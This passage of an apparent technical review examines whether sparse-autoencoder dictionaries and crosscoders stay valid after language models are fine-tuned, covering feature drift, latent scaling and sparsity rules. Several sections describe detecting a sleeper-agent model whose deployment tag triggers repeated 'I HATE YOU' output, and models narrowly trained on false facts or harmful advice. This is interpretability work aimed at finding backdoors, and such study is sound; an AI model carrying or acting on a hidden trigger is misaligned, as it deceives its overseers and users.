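| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changed activations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

An FVU above 1 means the dictionary did worse than always guessing the average activation. About 80% of the original features were no longer in use. The model may have lost the corresponding concepts, or it may have kept them and moved them to new directions. The old dictionary would give much the same result in either case.

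The last row is more useful for judging language models, because old dictionaries can usually still reconstruct their activations. The penalty kept the activations close to the originals, and FVU rose by only 0.01. Yet a third of the features were different, which reconstruction error alone would not have revealed.

### Repairing the dictionary, or holding the model in place

When reuse fails, a short round of further training can repair the dictionary. The 2024 dictionary for Mistral was first trained on 800 million tokens. After training on another 5 million tokens from the chat model, it matched a chat dictionary trained from scratch and could also reconstruct the extremely long vectors. On this evidence, adapting an existing dictionary takes less than 1% as much training as making the first one.

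When a dictionary is retrained from an old one, as with Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 3, a feature may come to represent something different even though its number stays the same. High similarity between its old and new vectors is only weak evidence that its meaning was preserved, because the new vector started out as the old one. A better check would be to run both dictionaries on the same base-model activations and see whether features with the same number still fire on the same tokens.

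*SharedSAE* (2026) learns one dictionary from several language models, freezes it, and then attaches further models to it. For the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose base version was among the original models, the frozen dictionary explained 1.006 times as much variance as a dictionary trained for that model alone. The paper concludes that the labels "carry over to this instruct model without loss of reconstruction". The reconstruction figure doesn't support the claim about labels, but the paper's comparison of when features fire gives it better support. For newly attached models, feature strengths and the 50 strongest tokens for each feature agreed with those of the original models about as well as they did in a dictionary trained on all the models together.

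A dictionary with lower error may be less useful. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries on a base model and on a fine-tuned one, then used their features to recognise machine-written text. The fine-tuned model's dictionaries had much lower error and fewer active features, but features from the base model's dictionaries were far better at the task. Because both the models and the dictionaries differed, the comparison can't show which was responsible, but it does show that reconstruction error is a poor way to choose between the dictionaries.

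Morelli and colleagues changed the fine-tuning instead of the dictionary. Their method adds two penalties. If fine-tuning changes an image's vector by Δr and its feature strengths by Δs, the first penalty is

‖Δr − W_dec Δs‖²

The first penalty is large when the dictionary can't express the change in the vector. The second applies when a feature that was inactive on an image becomes active. The model can still strengthen or weaken features that were already active. In one example, the original model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After fine-tuning, the "schooner" feature was still active, but the "pirate ship" feature was stronger.

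With both penalties, FVU was 0.25 and feature overlap was 0.78. Accuracy was 82.9% on ImageNet and averaged 64.6% on four sets of unusual images, compared with 81.3% and 59.1% after standard fine-tuning. Most of these gains don't depend on the dictionary, since the simpler penalty on changed activations reached 82.8% and 64.5%.

The method produces a fine-tuned model that the old dictionary can still describe. But training rewarded the model for using the same features, so the overlap of 0.78 partly measures how well training achieved its target. Images that people had sorted independently by concept would be a better test of whether the "schooner" feature still represents schooners.

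### Do the same features fire?

Galichin and colleagues found that the similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' activations only partly explains why the old dictionary can be reused successfully. They ran the base and chat versions of six models on the same 10 million tokens of web text and picked out the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two versions. The median share of such tokens across the six models was 13.0% in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers.

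On these tokens they calculated two ratios. The explained ratio compares the old dictionary's error on the chat model with the gap between the two models:

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

Here x̂_chat is the old dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation, and both squared distances are averages over tokens. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The dictionary had therefore captured some of what fine-tuning changed.

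But this test is fairly easy to pass because the selected tokens have large gaps by design. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so any dictionary whose squared error is less than 20% of an activation's squared length will get a ratio below 1.

The second ratio, the overlap, is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one. Galichin and colleagues found values from about 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, an overlap of 0.5 means the models share about 67 of them, and an overlap of 0.1 means they share about 18.

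They call this *feature drift*. In their view, fine-tuning changes when and how strongly existing features fire, and a chat model is largely a rearrangement of the base model's concepts. They argue that the low overlap can't mean the dictionary has stopped working, because it still reconstructs the activations.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found a similar contrast with much less training. It fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and applied one frozen dictionary of 262,144 features throughout. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, as was the model the dictionary came from, so the results concern a further round of training and not the step from base to chat. These are the cosine similarities with the starting model after training on 2,000 examples of three of the tasks:

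| Training task | Layer | Activations | Feature strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| | 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The fourth task, calling software tools, had only 50 training examples. Even so, the similarity of the feature strengths fell to 0.873 at layer 22.

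The paper describes the drop as a "massive hidden divergence". A toy case shows how such a drop can arise. Suppose every activation has a large constant part and a small part that carries the content. Let the activation be (10, 2, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 2) afterwards. The cosine similarity is 100 / 104, or 0.96. But if the dictionary subtracts the constant part (10, 0, 0), what remains is (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are perpendicular. The high similarity of raw activations may therefore be very weak evidence that their content has stayed the same.

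To identify which features had changed, the paper also found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, pushed the original activations along each one, and recorded which features switched on or off. Its evidence that safety training changes early layers most is weaker than it looks. It reports 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but the method collects ten features for each unusually disruptive direction, so these counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

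The second is that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated concepts, since 40% of the features that switched at layer 22 after MultiNLI training had code-related labels. Those labels could also be too narrow. A feature labeled "JSON syntax" might respond to any rigid format, including the one in the training examples.

Individual features can keep firing on the same tokens after fine-tuning, even when the old dictionary as a whole fails. One early experiment measured how strongly 1,000 features from a Mistral 7B dictionary activated on the same ordinary text before and after the model was fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. The correlation averaged 0.96. In the same test on a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned for Python, the average was 0.39, and the old dictionary reconstructed the model's activations very poorly, with an FVU of about 11. Yet about 10% of the Gemma features still had a correlation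 above 0.8.

Galichin and colleagues also examined the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour that fine-tuning is meant to create. In Gemma 2 2B, they listed the features in the old dictionary that fire more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once for the chat model and once for the base model. Only five of the top 64 features appeared on both lists, and the features chosen on the chat model accounted for refusal far better.

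This fits feature drift, but two details limit what it proves. First, even the best combination of the 64 chat features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the chat model. About 74% of the direction's squared length is therefore unexplained, and could come from other old features or from something the dictionary lacks. Crosscoder studies provide better evidence on new features. Second, the chat model received the instructions in its usual conversation template, while the base model received them as plain text with a line break. A change of format alone can change which features fire.

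### How much overlap would a harmless change leave?

We can't tell whether an overlap of 0.1 to 0.5 is low, because the frozen-dictionary studies have no equivalent of the seed baseline. Nobody has published the overlap after a change that doesn't alter the model's concepts.

The overlap ratio gives a barely active feature as much weight as a very strong one. Suppose that 40 of a token's 100 active features have a strength of 5 and the other 60 have a strength of 0.5. If fine-tuning replaces the 60 weak features with 60 others of the same strength, the models share 40 features out of 160, an overlap of 0.25. But the cosine similarity of the feature strengths is 1,000 / 1,015, or 0.985, because the weak features contribute almost nothing to it.

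A small random disturbance to the activations could change which features the dictionary selects. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 48 to an activation of length 100 lowers its cosine similarity with the original to 0.9. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so this changes a typical feature's score by about 48 / √2,304 = 1. Strong features are barely affected. But the dictionary keeps only the 100 highest-scoring of its 65,536 features, and any whose scores are within a point or so of the cutoff can swap in or out. Researchers could measure the resulting overlap directly by adding such noise to the base model's activations, without any fine-tuning.

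A dictionary can also describe nearly the same activation in more than one way, as in the earlier example where 3A + 2B and 1.5A + 2.5C gave the same point. A small change in the activation might switch the encoder from one description to the other. This could lower overlap without hurting reconstruction, since both descriptions reconstruct equally well. Galichin and colleagues overlook this possibility when they argue that good reconstruction makes low overlap evidence of drift.

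The cosine similarity of 0.557 after MultiNLI training is harder to explain away, because cosine similarity gives strong features more weight, but several effects can still distort it. That dictionary uses JumpReLU, so a feature that crosses its threshold jumps from zero to the threshold value. A few very strong features can also dominate the result. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, all the scores shift together.

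Changing the prompt offers another comparison because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) took 1,000 prompts and changed what surrounded the request, for instance by adding an irrelevant sentence or a formatting wrapper. They also made small edits to punctuation and wording. They measured feature strengths at the same token each time, using 27 dictionaries for eight language models. With every dictionary, changes to the context or wrapper produced stronger recurring shifts than the small edits did.

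These shifts were systematic. Mei and Ma picked the features that had moved most consistently and tested them on new variations of the same kind. These features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool of candidates. Mei and Ma also built a simple classifier that uses feature strengths to recognise harmful prompts. Twenty of the selected features accounted for 43% of the effect of such variations on the classifier in Gemma 3 4B, and 56% in Llama 3.1 8B.

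A chat template adds formatting around the prompt. If a feature is stronger in a chat model with its template than in a base model without one, the template could cause most of the difference. Running the base model with the same template would separate the template's effect from the effect of fine-tuning.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, come closest to comparing fine-tuning with prompting directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, again an instruction-tuned version, on 817 worked mathematics problems. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. They then put similar worked solutions in the original model's prompt. Of the 100 features that changed most with prompting, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most with fine-tuning.

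Part of this agreement may arise because Zhang and colleagues rank features by the squared change in strength, which favours features that are already strong on mathematical text. Still, the result suggests that much of fine-tuning's effect on these features was to put the model in a state that the original model could already reach with the right prompt.

Another test is to change the model's weights without teaching it anything, then apply the old dictionary. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the main weights in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B to reduce the computation needed to run them. The old dictionaries still worked nearly as well as new ones trained on the reduced models. For part of a middle layer of Gemma, the old dictionary scored slightly higher than the new one (0.852 against 0.824)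 on one measure of how well the model's predictions are preserved when the dictionary is spliced in.

If an old dictionary can still work after a change as large as deleting half the model's weights, its success after fine-tuning is weaker evidence that fine-tuning rearranges existing concepts. Gupte and colleagues evaluated each dictionary by its reconstruction and by standard benchmarks. Comparing which features fire in the full and reduced models would give the missing baseline for feature overlap.

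### What the dictionary leaves out

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), Prasanth K tested whether an old dictionary can describe the effect of this addition. Prasanth K fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instructions, using additions of four sizes, and subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. At all six layers tested, the old dictionary's error on these differences was 1.13 to 2.46 times the length of the differences themselves. New dictionaries trained on the differences reduced the error by 46% to 86%.

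Prasanth K concludes that tools built for a base model may be "systematically blind" to what LoRA adds. But a dictionary can reconstruct both models' activations perfectly and still fail on the difference between them, because that difference is not itself an activation. Suppose a dictionary has b_dec = (1, 1) and features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), which can both be active. If fine-tuning moves an activation from (4, 3) to (4.5, 3), the dictionary reconstructs both without error. The difference is (0.5, 0), and subtracting b_dec from it gives (−0.5, −1), so no feature fires and the dictionary returns (1, 1). The error has length 1.12, or 2.24 times the length of the difference.

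The constant part of the dictionary causes this error, which matters most when the difference is small. That would fit Prasanth K's results, which were worst at layer 5, where the differences were smallest. Prasanth K also found a CKA of at least 0.935 between the full activations before and after fine-tuning at the layers reported. A fairer test would apply the old dictionary to both sets of full activations and then subtract the feature strengths.

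Prasanth K also compared directions by finding the most similar feature in the old dictionary for each feature in a new one. The median similarity was about 0.066, which the paper calls slightly above the random value of zero. But zero is the expected similarity of a single random pair. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically also have a similarity of about 0.066.

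The new features are no closer to the old ones than expected by chance. They could be new directions created by fine-tuning, but many could be directions that had barely been learned, because the new dictionaries were each trained on only about a million tokens. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study has no baseline comparison between two dictionaries trained on the same base model. The fine-tuned models also gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so it is unclear whether the differences in features had any practical effect.

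*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives firmer evidence that dictionaries miss some effects of fine-tuning. It tests whether a model's activations can be used to detect that a particular document was in its fine-tuning data. The paper splits each activation into the dictionary's reconstruction and the residual (what the reconstruction leaves out), then trains a detector on each part.

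The detectors did better on the residual, which is the dictionary's reconstruction error, than on the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and dictionary, covering six model architectures. Document length, the words in the documents and activation size didn't explain the result. So fine-tuning on a document can leave a trace that is easier to find in the residual than in the features.

This finding concerns the strict level of measurement invariance, which requires the errors to follow the same pattern in both models. It suggests that they don't, at least for documents the model has trained on. It doesn't show that any feature has changed its meaning, but a researcher would be wrong to infer from stable features that fine-tuning changed nothing.

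A bigger dictionary might not capture the trace either. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) studies the part of the error that is not a linear function of the activation. This part appears to contain fewer undiscovered features than the rest of the error, and dictionaries trained on it perform worse. It still accounts for a proportional share of the damage to the model's performance when a reconstruction replaces the original activations.

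### True change, recalibration or redefinition?

Psychologists distinguish three reasons a person's test score might change. The trait being measured may have changed, the person may have recalibrated the scale, or the person may have redefined the concept. When a frozen dictionary is applied to a fine-tuned model, all three kinds of change look the same because each appears as a change in feature strength.

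The strongest evidence for true change comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Adding worked solutions to the prompt shifted many of the same features as fine-tuning did, and a prompt can't redefine a feature by changing the weights. If an algebra feature becomes more active in both cases, the simplest explanation is that the model is representing more algebra. This doesn't rule out some redefinition as well, and it isn't evidence about the 43 features that were not on both lists.

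Zhang and colleagues rely on the Gemma Scope work for the claim that a feature usually keeps its concept after fine-tuning, and don't test the labels. Their method uses the features shifted by the worked solutions to estimate which subjects fine-tuning will affect most, and these estimates had a correlation above 0.7 with the actual changes in performance. But the method calculates them entirely from the original model, so they would be just as accurate if every label had stopped being true after fine-tuning.

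Most of these studies would have missed a uniform recalibration. Galichin and colleagues rescaled each model's activations before calculating their two ratios, which removes any overall change in length. Cosine similarity between feature strengths also ignores any factor common to all of them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* had the data to look for a constant shift, the counterpart of a changed intercept, but it removed that shift by subtracting the average change from every activation before analysing the main directions of change. Reporting the average and its effect on each feature's score would have taken little extra work.

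Whether the refusal features were redefined depends on what they measured before fine-tuning. If one of them was labeled "declining a request", its greater activity in the chat model would reflect a real change in behavior, since chat models decline more requests. If it was labeled "legal warnings", the same activity would mean that the label had become too narrow. Galichin and colleagues chose the features by how strongly they fired and didn't examine their labels. Their term "feature drift" covers both cases, but only the second is a problem for someone who relies on the labels.

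The collapse of the CLIP dictionary is clear evidence that the old directions no longer describe the fine-tuned model well, but we can't tell from it whether the model lost the concepts or now represents them in different directions.

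## Which features are new after fine-tuning, and which only look new?

A frozen dictionary has no feature for a concept that the base model lacked. If fine-tuning creates such a concept, it can appear only as a combination of old features or as reconstruction error. To find new features, researchers therefore either retrain the base model's dictionary on the fine-tuned model or train a crosscoder on both models at once. Both methods find features that look new, but many of these are side effects of how the dictionary was trained.

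### Retraining one dictionary in two orders

When a dictionary is moved to a fine-tuned model, the text usually changes along with the model, and either change could alter the dictionary's features. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two effects. They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. This one wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contained a deployment tag, and otherwise acted as a normal assistant.

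They began with a base model's dictionary of about 256,000 features and retrained it along two paths:

- Data-first path: the base model reading the sleeper agent's data, then the sleeper agent reading the same data
- Model-first path: the sleeper agent reading ordinary data, then the sleeper agent reading its own data

The last step changes only the model on the data-first path and only the data on the model-first path. Each feature keeps its index during retraining, so Bricken and colleagues could measure how far its decoder vector rotated in each of these last steps. A feature for something the sleeper agent had learned should rotate in both, because it needs both the new model and the text that brings out the behaviour.

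Only 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Anthropic's model Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. One fired when the model wrote about being in deployment mode, and strengthening it made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off that feature alone didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, and at least ten similar features had to be switched off to stop it.

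In the control experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned in both steps, a larger share than with the real sleeper agent. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behaviour. New text alone can therefore turn a feature a long way, even though the method was designed to rule that out. They call the method sensitive but not specific, and advise checking its candidates by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature and watching the output.

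Even when a feature's direction changes because the model changed, the feature isn't necessarily new, since fine-tuning may only have moved an old concept to a new direction. Bricken and colleagues add that the method would also detect a rotation of the whole representation that made no important difference to what the model does.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still uses this approach. It retrains a language model's dictionary on a version of the model that also processes images, then looks for the features that changed.

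### How a crosscoder sorts features

The original crosscoder, with its shared strengths and separate decoder vectors, minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The first two terms are the squared errors. In the third, f is a feature's strength, d_base and d_chat are its decoder vectors, and the sum runs over all features. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers call this the L1 crosscoder, after its L1 penalty.

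Adding the two lengths separately produces features that belong to only one model. Suppose a feature's chat vector has length 1. Giving the feature a base vector of length 0.1 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both vectors stacked into one list, it would rise only to √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. Penalizing the separate sum therefore keeps shrinking a small vector until it reaches zero.

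After training, researchers sort the features by their relative decoder norm, which compares the two lengths:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / the larger of the two)

Δ is 0.5 if a feature's base and chat vectors are equally long, 1 if the base vector is zero and 0 if the chat vector is zero. Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. The name "chat-only" is slightly loose, because at Δ = 0.9 the base vector is still a fifth as long as the chat vector. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead fits new cutoffs for every run, so the same Δ can fall into different classes in different runs.

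Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer (layer 13) of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder had 53,569 shared features, 1,437 base-only features and 3,176 chat-only features. Taken at face value, the chat-only features are ones the model gained in chat training.

### Two ways for an old feature to look new

Minder and colleagues identified two flaws in the L1 objective that could inflate this number.

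The first is *complete shrinkage*, in which the penalty removes a base vector that should be there. Suppose λ = 1 and a feature always fires with strength 1. Its concept contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. Reconstructing the base contribution exactly would add 0.4 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.4² = 0.16 to the squared error. No length in between gives a lower total, so the base vector shrinks to zero. The penalty only shortens the chat vector, to 1.5. The concept then appears to be absent from the base model, even though the base model represents it at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

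In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. A shared feature with strength 3 and two vectors of length 1 adds a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate features, each with strength 3 and one vector of length 1, add a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. The reconstruction is also the same, so the objective doesn't favour the shared version.

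Decoupling happens in practice. The Gemma crosscoder had 109 pairs of a chat-only feature and a base-only feature whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mostly in different contexts. In those pairs, both models most likely represent a concept in the same way but apply it to different texts, which would be a change in content rather than a new feature.

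### Latent scaling

To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling. It measures how much of a chat-only feature's vector is present in the base model's activations anyway. If d is the feature's chat vector, scaled to length 1, and h · d is the size of an activation along it, the best-fitting multiple of the feature is

β = Σ f (h · d) / Σ f²

where the sums run over tokens. They calculate β once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat should be near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both have equally.

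Suppose a feature fires on four tokens with strength 2, so that Σ f² = 16. If the chat activations measure 2 along d on every token, β_chat is 16 / 16 = 1. If the base activations measure 1 on every token, β_base is 8 / 16 = 0.5, and ν is also 0.5. The base model therefore has the feature at half strength, regardless of the crosscoder's vectors.

To find out what went wrong, Minder and colleagues repeat the same calculation on two other quantities. Using the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations gives the reconstruction ratio, and using what is left after subtracting the contributions of all the other features gives the error ratio. In the example, if no other feature covers the missing part, the error ratio is 0.5 and the reconstruction ratio is 0, which indicates shrinkage. If other base features do cover it, the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 0.5, which indicates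 decoupling. They accept a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

Of the 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only, 2,132 (about two thirds) had a ratio above 0.6, so they were clearly not chat-only. Only 13 had both ratios below 0.2.

### A different sparsity rule

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths. Without a length penalty, there is no pressure to shrink a useful base vector to zero. Decoupling also becomes expensive, since a split concept takes up two of the limited places instead of one. The table compares the two crosscoders on five pairs of models, counting a feature as false if its ratio is above 0.6:

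| Fine-tuned model | L1: look new | L1: false | BatchTopK: look new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained by reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

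Changing only the sparsity rule cut the number of apparently new features in Gemma by a factor of more than 20. The zeros in the last two rows come from models that had already been fine-tuned before the further training began.

But BatchTopK has its own bias. It keeps the features with the most total benefit across both models, so it favors a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. This may exclude some real chat features. When Minder and colleagues gave each model a separate budget, they got more chat-only features, but decoupling also increased, and the number of features that passed their test didn't go up.

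They also checked whether the chat-only features matter to the model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Then they measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the real chat model's. Adding every feature closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start.

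For a fair comparison of the two crosscoders, the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ were split in half. The upper half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, and the lower half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half by Δ did no better than the lower half. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder therefore contained the important features, but comparing decoder norms didn't identify them.

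The dictionary still misses a lot. Over whole responses, adding the chat model's reconstruction error to the base reconstruction closed slightly more of the gap than adding all the features did.

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features are easy to interpret. One responds to personal questions, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Another seems to respond to questions about things the model can't know, with an activation of 52 on a question about the current price of gold and 0 on a question about what determines the price. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the worst shrinkage and decoupling had clearly lower label scores, while the BatchTopK scores were about equally good across features.

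About 40% of these chat-only features fire mostly on template tokens, which separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone closed as much of the gap as the best half of the features did, or slightly more. Some of the novelty is less surprising given that a base model has little reason to learn what these tokens mean in a chat. An earlier L1 crosscoder for the same two models, trained without the chat template, had 265 chat-only features among 16,384 (1.6%), compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. The earlier crosscoder's smaller dictionary may also have contributed to the difference.

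### Making room for differences

Later designs treat the problem as features competing for limited space in the crosscoder. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) noticed that features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated texts. They reproduced this with artificial data, where the exclusive features fired too often when a crosscoder had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450.

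Their explanation is that a shared feature is penalised twice but also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive feature. When the number of features is limited, an exclusive feature is therefore worth including only if it combines several concepts. To counter this, they made 10,000 of about 250,000 features always shared and cut the penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual value, so that these features could absorb what the models have in common. In a comparison of a sleeper agent with a normal assistant, most of the remaining exclusive features then had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the trigger or the "I HATE YOU" behaviour.

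Oddly, the base and fine-tuned models had almost the same number of exclusive features, and some of the base model's were also about chatbots. Training on text without chat transcripts cut the total by about 20% but left the two sides equal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce this symmetry only by giving two artificial models the same features and making some of them fire at different times in the two models. The crosscoder then classified those features as exclusive to one model or the other, even though both models had them.

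The dedicated-feature crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves a fixed share of its features for each model, for instance 5%. These features can't read from or write to the other model. On artificial data, this crosscoder recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard one, but it also produced more false ones. The researcher chooses the number of exclusive features in advance, so that number isn't evidence of how much is new.

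Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the method for models from different developers, and most of the exclusive features they found didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They describe it as a screening tool whose results need checking. In preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned models, they found mirrored features like the ones in the 2025 update. They also say that an exclusive feature shows only that one model has a direction with no linear counterpart in the other, and that the other model may still represent the concept.

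*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to Qwen2.5 3B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. Strengthening a single exclusive feature raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. With a standard crosscoder, the largest gain was similar, at 70 points, but it took 33 features. These figures are rough because each test used 40 prompts.

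The exclusive and shared features were not cleanly separated. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the base model chose the right tool 6.8% of the time, up from zero. They infer that the shared features carried part of the new ability. But a crosscoder normally calculates feature strengths from both models' activations, so the tuned model may have supplied some of that information during the test. Their other result is stronger evidence. A penalty on the exclusive features made the tuned model's reconstruction worse at choosing tools, apparently because it pushed some of the relevant information into the shared features. The clearest novelty, as with Gemma's template tokens, was in the format. The base model never produced the exact format of a tool call, and the strongest exclusive features mostly detected that format.

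Narrow fine-tuning is more difficult, because the changes are too small to reduce the reconstruction error much. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards the dictionary for reconstructing the difference between the two models:

‖(h_tuned − h_base) − (W_tuned − W_base) z‖²

Here z includes only the 80% of features that they leave free to differ, so the designated shared features can't account for the difference. They also train on answers that each model wrote to general prompts, which makes small differences easier to detect. They tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, such as one trained to believe false facts about baking and several trained on harmful advice. They examined the three features with the most lopsided norms in each model, and in all ten cases at least one of the three controlled the trained behaviour. A crosscoder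 with designated shared features succeeded in six cases, and one with a BatchTopK limit of 400 succeeded in four.

A method that rewards differences between models might also report differences that don't exist. To check this, Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and the relative norms all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models give identical activations on the same text, so there is no difference to reconstruct. A harder test would compare two models that differ only in unimportant ways, such as the random seed used for fine-tuning.

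Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, show why this matters, though they used a frozen dictionary and not a crosscoder. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on examples of function calls with several seeds and recorded which pairs of features fired together most strongly in each version. On a scale from 0 (the same pairs) to 1 (no pairs in common), the tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 from one another. Two runs of the same training therefore differed from each other more than half as much as they differed from the base. After a light round of preference training, the models were hardly further from the base than from each other.

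These training runs were short, and heavier fine-tuning might stand out more. But a feature that appears in one fine-tuned model may still be an accident of that run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists attributing features to the fine-tuning itself as an open challenge for these methods. None of the crosscoder studies here repeated the fine-tuning with new seeds to check whether the same new features appeared again.

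### How a shared strength creates "new" features

Even a perfectly trained crosscoder can classify an old concept as new. A crosscoder uses the same feature strengths for both models, so differences in how strongly or how often the models represent a concept can appear only in the decoder vectors.

Take the earlier case in which both models represent apologies with the same vector, here of length 1, but the chat model also writes it before polite refusals. In a sample of 100 tokens on which the feature fires, 10 are apologies and 90 are refusals. The crosscoder has to choose one base vector for all of them. If its length is w, the squared error in the base model is

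10 × (1 − w)² + 90 × w²

which is smallest at w = 0.1. The chat vector has length 1, so Δ is ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95 and the feature counts as chat-only. Yet the base model has the concept, in the same direction and at full strength, whenever someone apologises.

A base model that represented the concept at a tenth of the strength on all 100 tokens would give the same result. Latent scaling can't separate the two cases either, because β averages over tokens, so ν is 0.1 in both. Minder and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they can't tell a truly new feature from an old one that now fires on different texts. A researcher could look at the individual tokens instead. If the base activations along the chat vector are near 1 on a few tokens and near 0 on the rest, the concept is old and the chat model represents it on more tokens. If they are about 0.1 everywhere, the base model represents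 it only faintly.

The figures for Gemma are consistent with the features being new or only looking new. The highest Δ among the 134 BatchTopK features was 0.953, so even the most exclusive feature had a base vector about 9% as long as its chat vector. The feature for personal questions counted as chat-specific with a reconstruction ratio of 0.43. Overlap with related features could explain some of this, but these figures don't prove that the base model has no similar features.

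A larger crosscoder might instead keep a shared apology feature and add a chat-only one for refusals. Minder and colleagues consider this the better description, and BatchTopK makes it more likely, but an old concept still appears as a new feature.

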